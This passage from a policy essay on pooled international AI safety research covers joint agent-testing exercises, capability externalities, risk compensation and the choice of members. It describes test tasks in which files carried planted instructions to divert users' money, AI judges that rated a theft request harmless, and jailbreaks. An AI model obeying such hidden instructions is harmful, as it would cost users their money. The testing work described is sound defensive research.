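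Its most concrete scientific work has been three joint tests of AI models. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it made up information when it was supposed to answer from a given text.

The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. According to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), contains separate analyses of nine languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. In Kiswahili, for example, models sometimes gave part of a harmful answer while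 warning against using it, a problem that a developer testing only in English could easily miss.

### The test of AI agents

The third test, in July 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the part on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

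For the first part, two models attempted 158 tasks in English and eight other languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a request to read a file that contained an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was ambiguous or easy to handle carelessly, so a safe agent would ask a question first or leave out a password.

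The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. In the previous exercise, which used conversations instead of tools, the best pass rates were about 99%. Seah and colleagues take this as a sign that agents are harder to make safe, though they warn that the two exercises used different models and topics.

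I would also be careful with these percentages because they mix dangerous behaviour with simple incompetence. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't get its tools to work, and agents often failed harmless tasks (about 30% in English). Each model did the tasks only once in each language, although agents sometimes refused one task and carried out a similar one.

Human annotators are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use one AI model to judge another's work. Seah and colleagues compared two such judges with human annotators. One disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The judges were usually too lenient. In one case, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. An institute that relied on such judges could declare a dangerous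 agent safe.

In the cybersecurity part, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on 40 professional-level hacking puzzles and 79 coding tasks, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time, such as the tools available or the amount of text the agent could process, to learn how much a score depends on the set-up. Differences in set-up can lead two laboratories to get different results for the same model, even if both test it honestly.

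All three exercises were mainly about how to test AI models and did little to make them safer directly. That aim is modest, but it fits the public-good argument, because every institute needs good testing methods and no company has much reason to work out why automatic judges fail in Telugu.

### Who did the work, and the change of purpose

The members did not contribute equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published record of each member's role in the three tests. In every test, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them. For the third test, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own instruments.

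It is unclear whether Canada and Kenya chose this role or had no alternative. Either way, Adan and colleagues show that a member of a network can take part for years without becoming able to do the research alone, which is a weakness of networks. The automatic judges were also least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people most likely to notice such errors had little control over the instruments. Adan and colleagues recommend that participants get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test. A joint laboratory could arrange this more easily than a network, because researchers from every member country would use the same machines.

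The network's purpose has also narrowed. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) announced its mission, it described its members as technical organisations that would advance AI safety, explain the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions. In December 2025, after meeting in San Diego, the members adopted the current name and made the United Kingdom their coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the new focus as the science of measuring and evaluating AI.

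The word "safety" had become awkward for at least one member, the United States. The Trump administration had already renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as a move away from safety. The United States was one of the two governments that Ho and colleagues expected to lead their project. It did not take part in the third joint test but remains in the network, and the neutral name may have made it easier to stay.

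Measurement is a necessary part of safety research, but only one part. A good test can show that a model helps people commit fraud without showing how to train a model that doesn't. The network's main product since the change is a guide to best practice for outside evaluators, finished around the time of a meeting in Seoul in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists what the guide covers, including how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, and find out what a model can do at its best. The network plans more guidance, especially on agents. Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after the third.

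### A fund for alignment research

The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, comes closer to paying for solutions. It is a fund for alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It has no laboratory or formal member states, and it gives grants to researchers who stay where they are.

The British government announced the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million in funding. The first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, two British public research funders, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and the AI developer Anthropic. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and Amazon offered computing time. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft joined, bringing the total to about £27 million, and the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

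Anthropic and OpenAI are fierce competitors, so it is encouraging that both contribute to research that either can use. But the fund's £27 million is only about a thousandth of what Juijn and colleagues want for their European developer. Some of the money also comes from companies whose products the research may criticise, which raises Frazier's worry about independence. Having a public body choose the projects reduces this danger, but the fund would be safer still if it could survive the loss of any one company's money.

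A fund is easy to join and quick to set up, and it lets a good team in a small country take part without moving. It can't do much for projects that need a large shared cluster of chips or long-term access to a secret model. For those projects, the members need either a laboratory or an agreement with somebody who owns one.

### What Halden did for nuclear safety

The Halden Reactor Project in Norway is probably the closest precedent for a joint safety laboratory. It began in 1958 under the organisation that became the Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Norway's Institute for Energy Technology ran a small research reactor, and the members agreed on which experiments to do there. In the project's last years, about 20 countries took part through more than 100 organisations, including safety regulators, power companies and makers of nuclear fuel.

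The members shared the cost of a common research programme, usually renewed for three years at a time, and all of them received its results. Norway paid part of the cost as the host. A company that wanted to test its own fuel could pay for a separate experiment and keep the results to itself. Ho and colleagues suggest a similar division, but Halden shared its common results with members first, while the Safety Project would publish its safety results for everyone.

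Researchers at Halden put instruments inside fuel rods and measured how the rods behaved while the reactor was running. They studied how fuel changes with age and what it does when the cooling fails. Regulators and companies used the measurements to check the computer models behind their safety limits. Another group built a simulated control room and studied how operators notice and respond to faults.

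Halden worked because its members needed the same facts and few of them could afford a reactor of their own to discover them. They also all wanted to prevent accidents at any plant, since a disaster at one can turn the public against the whole industry. AI companies may be in a similar position, because if one company's agent caused a catastrophe, governments would probably restrict its competitors as well.

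Pooled AI safety research differs from Halden's work in two important ways. Reactor designs change slowly, so a measurement from Halden could stay useful for decades, whereas a study of one AI model may be out of date within a year or two. A safety laboratory should therefore favour methods that will work on later models over detailed studies of current ones. Fuel makers could also send Halden a sample without giving away their whole business, but a developer that hands over its model weights gives away nearly everything.

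The institute closed the reactor for good in 2018, and the members lost a facility they had relied on for 60 years. The Nuclear Energy Agency then set up a programme, FIDES, which spreads experiments over several research reactors in different countries. A founder who expects to depend on a single data centre should arrange a second one before it is needed.

### Whether safety research has a goal to aim at

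Divyansh Kaushik and Matt Korda object to any giant project for AI safety. They were responding to calls in 2023 for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety, named after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. They argue that AI safety has no single goal for a large project to aim at, whereas the Manhattan Project had one clear goal and everyone could tell when it had succeeded.

The goal of pooled safety research is hard to define because "safe" means different things for a medical chatbot, an agent with access to a bank account and a model that can design viruses. Frazier also asks whether an international body should only evaluate models that companies send it or also develop ways to reduce the risks. Chatham House adds that some dangers appear only after people start using a system for a particular purpose, so a central laboratory might never see them. It suggests that safety may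 need more dynamic and distributed work than particle physics does.

Choosing a narrower goal is one way to answer the objection. In July 2026, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. A government that wanted to slow such development would need to know how fast it was going and would want to check that other countries were slowing down too. Tools for these jobs are easier to define than "safety", and every state could use them.

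Governments' best-known steps since then have been about oversight rather than the research effort that the letter requested. In September, six American companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, which has no formal means of enforcement. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) covers a separate letter from October, in which about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can hack and to keep a register of serious incidents. A few days before that letter, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

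The better reply to Kaushik and Korda is that a joint institution can fund many separate projects, as the Alignment Project does, without needing a single goal. If each of 60 projects has an independent 5% chance of an important result, there is about a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Nobody has to know in advance which one it will be, or agree on which problem is most important. Halden also worked this way. Its members kept choosing experiments that enough of them found useful, although they never solved nuclear safety as a whole.

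This argument depends on the projects being independent. If all 60 rely on the same idea and it is wrong, they will fail together, and the chance of success is close to 5% again. A committee that funds only the most fashionable approach can therefore spend a lot of money without diversifying. The committee should deliberately support some researchers who think the others are mistaken, and be willing to stop projects that aren't working.

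But if the projects are separate, most of them don't need to be in the same building. The portfolio reply therefore supports pooling money for safety research more than it supports building a large laboratory. Before asking for a laboratory, a founder should count how many of the planned projects need the same expensive machines, engineers or confidential models. If only a few do, a fund could pay for the rest right away.

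## Checking that safety research does not mostly advance capabilities

An institution that pays only for safety research can still make AI more dangerous. A method meant for safety may also make models more capable, a side effect known as a capability externality. Or the research may work, and developers may respond by moving faster, which is called risk compensation. A founder who wants a safety laboratory should check each project for both effects.

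### How a safety method made chatbots useful

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known example of a capability externality, which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that can already write. They have it produce two answers to the same question, and a person chooses the better one. After collecting thousands of these choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them.

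The reward model gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is A's score minus B's. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A scores one point more. The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. They also penalise it for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing, because otherwise it tends to produce strange answers that the reward model overrates.

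The method began as safety work because it is hard to write down what people want. A cleaning robot rewarded for each piece of rubbish it picks up may tip over the bin to collect more. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could instead teach a system by comparing short clips of its behaviour. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without anyone writing a formula for a good one.

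The same method also proved very valuable commercially. After only its first training, a language model just continues a text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In 2022, OpenAI used RLHF on a model with 1.3 billion weights and reported that people preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained with RLHF, came out later that year. The safety problem remains, as Bucknall and colleagues note, because users can still "jailbreak" such models, or talk them into breaking their rules.

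It is hard to say how much of this gain to attribute to safety research. Companies wanted helpful chatbots and might have found the method without it a year or two later. If so, the externality is that the gain came a year or two early, which is much smaller than the whole gain.

Even testing can advance capabilities as a side effect. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do may tell it to "think step by step". According to Bucknall and colleagues, this instruction made models much better at many tasks, and some developers now build it into their reasoning models.

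### What the Safetywashing study measured

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far common measures of AI safety actually measure capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean misrepresenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models and 27 base models (models that only continue a text) on 12 capabilities benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Then they gave each model a single capabilities score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This single score captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models and 78% among the base models.

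Next, they ranked the models on more than 20 safety tests and compared each ranking with the ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means that the two orders are the same, and 0% means that they are unrelated. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe. The capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

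| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (researchers use it to study how people can supervise AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
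| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to make it misbehave | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety tests mostly tracked capabilities. A company could raise its scores on these tests by training a larger model, then announce that it had made AI safer. But larger models were also more sycophantic and knew more about dangerous biology, so a founder can't assume that general progress will make AI safe.

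The choice of calibration measure affects how closely the results track a model's accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two common ways and compared the results with the models' accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy because it also rewards a model for being right. The other measure, which covers only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1%. A laboratory that set a target for the Brier score could therefore reach it by making its models more accurate, without improving their calibration.

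An important limit of the study is that it assessed tests rather than research projects. A new technique might make a particular model more truthful without making it better at mathematics, even though more truthful models also tend to be better at mathematics. Researchers can check this by keeping the model fixed and changing only the technique. Ren and colleagues accept that this works in principle but say that researchers tend to stop doing it once a test becomes popular. They also warn that a low correlation with capabilities doesn't prove that a test is good.

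Safetywashing has several proposed causes. Researchers known for safety work get the label for whatever they do next, companies want to look responsible, and scientists describe their work as safety research to win grants. A joint institution should worry most about the last of these, because it would be awarding grants.

The models in the study, such as Llama-3 70B, are now far behind the frontier, so the exact correlations are out of date. Later evidence is thinner. In the 2025 joint test of AI agents, the larger of two models passed twice as many safety tasks as the smaller, which fits the pattern, but two models can't establish a correlation. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, still considers it harder to tell safety research from capabilities research than to see how much compute a developer uses. A founder should therefore measure the overlap again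 on current models.

### When developers use up the safety gain

Risk compensation is a problem even for research with no capability externality. Suppose developers face a 10% risk of an accident for each unit of speed, and they are working at a speed of 1. New research halves the risk to 5% per unit. If they keep the same speed, the total risk falls from 10% to 5%. But if they feel safe enough to go 2.5 times as fast, it rises to 12.5%. (These numbers are invented, and simple multiplication works only while the risks are small.)

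If the developers went twice as fast as before, the risk would return to 10%, and the research would have let them go faster without making them any safer. If they went 1.5 times as fast, the risk would be 7.5%, and they would lose half of the safety gain. So how much the research reduces risk, if at all, depends on how developers respond.

People don't always take more risks when a safety measure protects them. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a review by Hedlund, who found this effect, called risk compensation, in some situations but not in others. Whether people compensate depends on how visible the safety measure is, how effective they think it is, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. AI developers seem likely to compensate on all four counts, because they know about new safety methods, can test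 them, gain from being faster and choose their own speed.

Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe modelled more formally how companies choose between safety and performance, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains their results. In their model, a safety breakthrough lets companies build a system that performs as well as before with less risk. But it also lets them build a more powerful system than they would have dared to build earlier, and competition pushes them to do so, which can cancel the entire benefit of the breakthrough.

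The result is different if companies already make their systems about as powerful as they can. They can't go much further, so safety research makes the existing systems safer. Oddly, small improvements in safety may therefore help most when companies are reckless, while only large improvements are sure to help if companies are fairly careful.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, reaches a similar conclusion about two states racing to use a risky technology. Each state can wait until it knows more, use a weaker but safer version, or use a stronger but more dangerous one. Better safety knowledge can raise total risk until the technology is safe enough, after which it lowers the risk. When the states are more hostile to each other, this change happens at a lower level of safety.

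A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A state can use a cautious version of a system with a 2% risk of disaster or a powerful version with a 20% risk. A disaster would do the state 100 units of harm, so choosing the powerful version adds 18 units of expected harm. If the military advantage is worth 10 units, the state chooses the cautious version. Suppose research then cuts the risk of the powerful version to 10%. Choosing it now adds only 8 units of expected harm, so the state switches to it, and the risk of disaster rises from 2% to 10%. To bring the risk back to 2%, researchers would have to make the powerful version as safe as the cautious one.

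If the state hates its rival so much that the advantage is worth 25, it uses the powerful version even before the safety research. The same research then cuts the risk from 20% to 10%. Hostility still makes the world more dangerous, but it also makes a safety improvement less likely to change the state's choice.

Modeling Cooperation calls a net rise in risk from safety research "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because in the model of Trager and colleagues it requires a particular rule for who wins and a safety improvement that works at every level of performance. Losing only part of the safety benefit is much more plausible.

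*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a working paper, tries to quantify that loss. It models three companies racing through a period in which AI goes from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The starting figure, a 75% chance of catastrophe, comes from an invented scenario rather than data. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and no company speeds up, the risk falls to 63%. But the companies respond by raising the share of their compute that goes to capabilities research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan tests, the faster race cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk.

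In Gan's model, when every company raises its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the risk falls to 53.6% if they keep racing and to 4.1% under a common rule on speed. But in the main version of the model, such a rule stretches the period from 18 months to 69, and few governments would accept a delay of more than four years. A milder limit would probably be easier to agree on and might still stop developers from using up some of the gain.

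Choosing cautious people to run AI companies may not prevent unsafe development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that appetite for risk alone didn't explain participants' unsafe choices. They also responded to their opponents and feared falling behind. Subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably improve safety either when their competitors are almost as careful, according to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023).

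### Developing protective technology first

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the idea that people should try to change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones and, where possible, slowing down dangerous ones. If an engineered virus and its vaccine will both exist one day, for example, it matters a great deal which comes first. For AI, this could mean learning how to detect deception before anyone builds a model that is good at it.

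The idea appeals to a joint institution because it doesn't require anybody to stop AI development for good. In the paper on allocating compute, Gan keeps every advance in capabilities on its original date but moves some compute from customer services to safety research, especially at the beginning. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or to 14% in a scenario where it starts at 25%. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period. The institution also has a reason to start early, because early safety research is worth more: it protects against everything that comes afterwards.

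One objection is that people can't tell in advance which research is protective. Ren and colleagues share the goal of improving safety faster than capabilities, but found that intuitive arguments were poor at predicting which tests would track capabilities. For example, resistance to jailbreaks was separate from general ability, but an older language test of resistance to misleading examples had a correlation of 81.5% with capabilities, despite seemingly good reasons to expect all forms of robustness to be separate. Gan adds that when safety work also advances capabilities, it changes the burden of any rule about how much safety research to do.

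Another objection is that protective research may depend on the technology it is supposed to precede. If no model has yet shown a kind of failure, researchers can test defences against it only on a simplified imitation. Ren and colleagues advise concentrating on problems that will remain or get worse as models improve. That helps, but a laboratory will still have to do some of its work after the dangerous models exist.

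Slowing the dangerous technology can also increase risk. Gan cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who show that faster progress can reduce the total risk over time if standing still is also dangerous. For example, delaying AI may also delay a defence against some natural or man-made disaster. But they treat technology as one thing that moves faster or slower, so their argument counts against slowing everything, not against developing protective technology sooner.

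Risk compensation is the hardest of these problems to avoid. If developers respond to early protective research by bringing forward their next model, the order in which protections and capabilities arrive may hardly change. Differential development therefore works best on problems where better protection gives developers little extra reason to go faster.

### Which research rivals could share

The checks so far test whether a project makes the world as a whole safer. A government considering work with a rival will also ask whether the project makes the rival stronger. Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager, assess this for four areas of safety work.

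Cooperation on AI safety research might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other technologies, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. Helping a rival catch up is mainly a worry for the country that is ahead. If the research would advance capabilities everywhere, that may be a reason not to do it at all, even alone.

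| Risk | Verification | Protocols | Infrastructure | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advances capabilities everywhere | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Helps a rival catch up | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Exposes other secrets | Minimal to moderate | Minimal | Moderate | Moderate |
| Gives a chance to do harm | Minimal to moderate | Minimal | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

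Verification seldom improves an AI system, because it only checks claims about the system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it. But inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security, and a rival that helps design verification tools could leave itself a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common way to report accidents involving AI or to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. Countries can write them mostly from what everyone already knows, so they reveal few secrets in doing so. The main risk is political, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to help their own industries.

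Infrastructure, such as shared computing clusters and software for experiments, has many uses, so people could use a cluster meant for safety research to train a dangerous model. But a partner's activity is easier to notice on a shared machine than on a private one.

Some evaluations, such as tests for bias, are harmless to share. Others require expert knowledge of biological weapons or cyberattacks, or reveal how to get the best performance out of a model. Joint testing may also give a rival access to the model.

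Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are best suited to cooperation between rivals. They consider the other two areas more difficult but don't advise against them. The network of government institutes runs its joint tests without China, so it has avoided the hardest version of the problem.

Enemies have cooperated on technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission, which was simple enough to explain without revealing how to build better bombs. Since 2017, China has been the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-authors.

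The ratings are judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave out the benefits of each area. They also rate broad areas, so a single project may be much safer or riskier than its area's rating suggests. For example, testing whether a model can design a virus is more sensitive than testing whether it is polite, but both are evaluations. Interpretability and training methods aren't among the four areas, so a founder has to assess those project by project.

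### Screening a research portfolio

A committee could screen each proposal in five steps:

1. **Ask who would pay for it otherwise.** If companies would do the work anyway, public money adds little safety and may bring new capabilities sooner.
2. **Measure the side effect on capabilities.** The researchers run a small pilot on a fixed model and test its safety and its capabilities before and after. They should choose a safety test that doesn't simply track capabilities.
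3. **Estimate how developers will respond.** If the research cuts the risk per unit of speed by half, its benefit disappears when developers double their speed. If it cuts the risk by 20%, an increase in speed of only 25% is enough.
4. **Check who will see the work.** The committee goes through Bucknall and colleagues' four risks for the members and for anyone else who will get the results.
5. **Decide, and set a date to decide again.** The committee can fund the project, fund it with conditions or leave it to others.

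The committee should include at least one engineer who builds frontier models, since that person is more likely to notice how a company would use the results. Applicants shouldn't score their own projects, because they have a reason to underestimate the side effects.

The next table applies the third step to three projects. The invented percentages compare the world with the project to the world without it. "Speed" includes capability externalities and risk compensation. Multiplying the first two columns gives the total risk.

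| Project | Risk per unit of speed | Speed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification tools, if they lead to an agreement to slow down | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Verification tools, if they don't | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Interpretability | 80% | 110% | 88% |
| Training for obedience | 80% | 140% | 112% |

**Verification tools** pass easily. Few customers would pay for a way to prove to China how many chips an American company is using, so the work probably needs public money. It doesn't make models more capable, and it can't make developers overconfident about their models. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing AI companies and finds that firms facing a high risk of disaster compared with their profits would like to stop if and only if their rivals stop. Reliable verification could let them stop together. If governments never reach an agreement, most of the money is wasted, but the tools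 have done little harm. The committee should fund them, develop them in the open and keep the details of data-centre security out of the shared work.

**Interpretability**, the study of what happens inside a model, is harder to judge. It could reveal that a model is hiding something from its users. It could also show engineers why one design works better than another, or give them enough confidence in a model to release it early. The Safetywashing study offers no guidance because Ren and colleagues found no well-established tests for this area. In the example, the project stops being worthwhile if developers go 25% faster instead of 10%, and nobody can predict the speedup that precisely. The committee should begin with pilots, prefer projects that look for specific dangers such as deception, and, before publication, have someone review any results that suggest how to build a stronger model.

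**Training methods that improve obedience to instructions** mostly fail this check. They resemble RLHF, and MT-Bench, which gives higher scores to helpful answers, had one of the higher correlations with capabilities. Companies would pay for most of this research anyway. A more obedient model may also be more useful to a criminal. But some of the work is worth keeping, such as teaching an agent to ignore malicious instructions hidden in a file. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models weren't generally better at resisting jailbreaks, so vulnerability to hidden instructions, a related weakness, may not go away as models improve. The committee could fund work on this weakness, provided the pilot shows little gain in general ability, and leave the rest to the companies.

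## Choosing the members

An institution's aim narrows the choice of members but seldom settles it. For example, tools for checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China could come from those two governments, the allies of one of them, or a centre that both trust. A founder can choose two states, a group of allies, a group open to rivals, or all 193 members of the United Nations. The entries in this table are judgements. "Legitimacy" means how widely people would accept the institution's decisions as fair.

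| Members | Speed | Trust | Security | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | Fast once the leaders agree, but one quarrel can stop everything | Most valuable if the two are rivals | Few places to protect, but a rival may be inside | Low: everyone else has to live with the result |
| A club of allies | Fairly fast | High among members, perhaps lower outside | Good if the members already share secrets | Moderate |
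| A group open to rivals | Fairly fast for basic research, slow for anything sensitive | Can grow as scientists work together | Poor, so it should do work it can publish | Fairly high |
| All UN members | Slow | Low at first | Poorest | Highest |

Secrets get much harder to keep as a group grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 1% chance per year of leaking a secret, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 2% a year with two members, about 10% with ten and 86% with 193. The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If each member has a 1% chance of blocking any given decision, 193 members with a veto would block 86% of decisions. A founder can avoid most of both risks by not giving every member a copy of the secrets or a veto, but then has to offer members some other reason to join.

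### A club of allies led by the United States

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues for an American-led club of companies and allied governments. His model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter jet, in which allies received technology, contracts and aircraft according to how much they paid. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

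Belfield ranks the partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. He places it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a hostile race, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own estimates, and he says the field has no consensus on them.

The United States would gain more than money from its allies. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, Britain and Canada have AI researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of electricity. These countries could threaten to work together without the United States, as in the proposals for a partnership of middle powers. Belfield thinks the threat might get them better terms, but he doubts Asian allies would carry it out, since they rely on American protection.

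In return for access, the allies would accept American control. The main data centres would be in the United States, American security agencies would guard them, and the American government would make the final decisions. Allies could object or leave, but they probably wouldn't have a vote. This arrangement would be fast, but it weakens the partnership's claim to legitimacy, because without a vote for its members it starts to look like a national project with foreign investors. Leaving also gets harder once a country has handed over its money and its best researchers. Belfield mentions that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. An ally should therefore get its rights of access in writing before it pays.

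Belfield would leave China out because he considers the risk of espionage too high, but he thinks the partnership could still reassure China. A surprise attack is harder to keep secret if several governments and companies have to know about it. The partners would also need to tell one another when a training run starts, how much compute it uses and what the safety tests found. They could share an edited version of this information with China without revealing the model.

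This is a clever use of the paperwork that any joint project produces. But the rankings compare only Western projects. A club may still frighten China a good deal, even if less than a secret American project would, particularly if the club also keeps China from buying the best chips. Allies can also be a security problem. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen.

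### A neutral hub for basic research

According to *International AI Institutions*, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger proposed a hub that a group of like-minded states would found and could later open to all states. The founders would perhaps also connect it to the UN through a cooperation agreement. The hub would do basic research, study AI's risks to society, develop norms for using AI, and train researchers.

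A hub that does basic research can admit rivals more easily because it would publish most of its results anyway, so spies would gain little by stealing them early. Scientists from different countries would also get to know one another, which could help their governments if they ever had to exchange technical information quickly after an accident.

However, basic research in AI can become a product very quickly. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a design for processing text that almost every modern chatbot uses. A hub that made a discovery like this would speed up all the competitors at once. The hub should therefore prefer subjects such as verification and common procedures, which researchers have judged the easiest for rivals to share.

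A hub also isn't neutral in practice if the host country refuses visas to Chinese or American researchers, or if one member can cut off the supply of chips for the hub's computers. The founders should check both before they choose a site.

### An organisation for every country

Kemp and colleagues wanted a UN AI Research Organization (UNAIRO). As *International AI Institutions* describes it, the organisation would build AI in the public interest, for example to help countries meet international targets. A secondary goal would be basic research on better AI techniques in the safest and most responsible environment possible.

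This proposal does best on legitimacy, because even a country without a large AI company could help decide whether the organisation should work first on crop diseases, translation or medical diagnosis. Such projects seldom require secrets about frontier AI, so poor security matters less than it would in a project to build the most powerful models.

Supporters of universal membership also argue that including everyone from the start might reduce the risk of conflict, and according to the same review, they point to the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project. Neither is a good precedent, because only 15 states signed the space station agreement and the main genome laboratories were in six countries. The participants in both projects had money, equipment or expertise to contribute.

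UN members can create a new body when its task is modest. In September 2024 they agreed to set up an international scientific panel on AI, which would assess research and need no laboratory. Eleven months later, in August 2025, they settled how its 40 experts would work.

The bigger obstacle is that the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, want different things from the UN. After the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, a Chinese spokesman said that the UN should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November, Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. A research organisation wouldn't regulate anyone, but its founders would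 have to convince the US government that it wouldn't become a regulator later.

### Starting small or starting with everyone

A small group can begin while a large one is still negotiating, and it can make mistakes with less serious consequences. CERN began with 12 member states in 1954 and now has 25, several of which were not independent countries when it was founded.

The disadvantage is that the founders write the rules for everyone else. Later members may find that the headquarters, the director's job and the best contracts have already gone to the founders. The founders may also lose interest in expansion once the institution succeeds, because a new member dilutes their influence and shares their advantage. A promise to open "eventually" therefore gives other countries little assurance on its own. The founding agreement should specify what a country must do to join, who decides and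 by when.

Including every state from the start avoids this unfairness, but each state can then make demands before the work begins. States with little interest in the research may agree only if the institution adopts their favourite project. The institution may end up with many goals and a small budget.

The choice of founding members depends on the aim. A safety laboratory can start with whoever is willing, but a project meant to end a race needs to include the main rival. If that rival can't be a full member at first, the founders could at least let it send observers or see the results of safety tests.

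Belfield's proposed partnership would begin with a pilot and then decide, about every one or two years, whether to pay for the next generation of chips and models. He intends these steps to limit financial risk, but each would also be a good time to admit new members or remove one that has broken the rules.

### What weapons scientists shared after the Cold War

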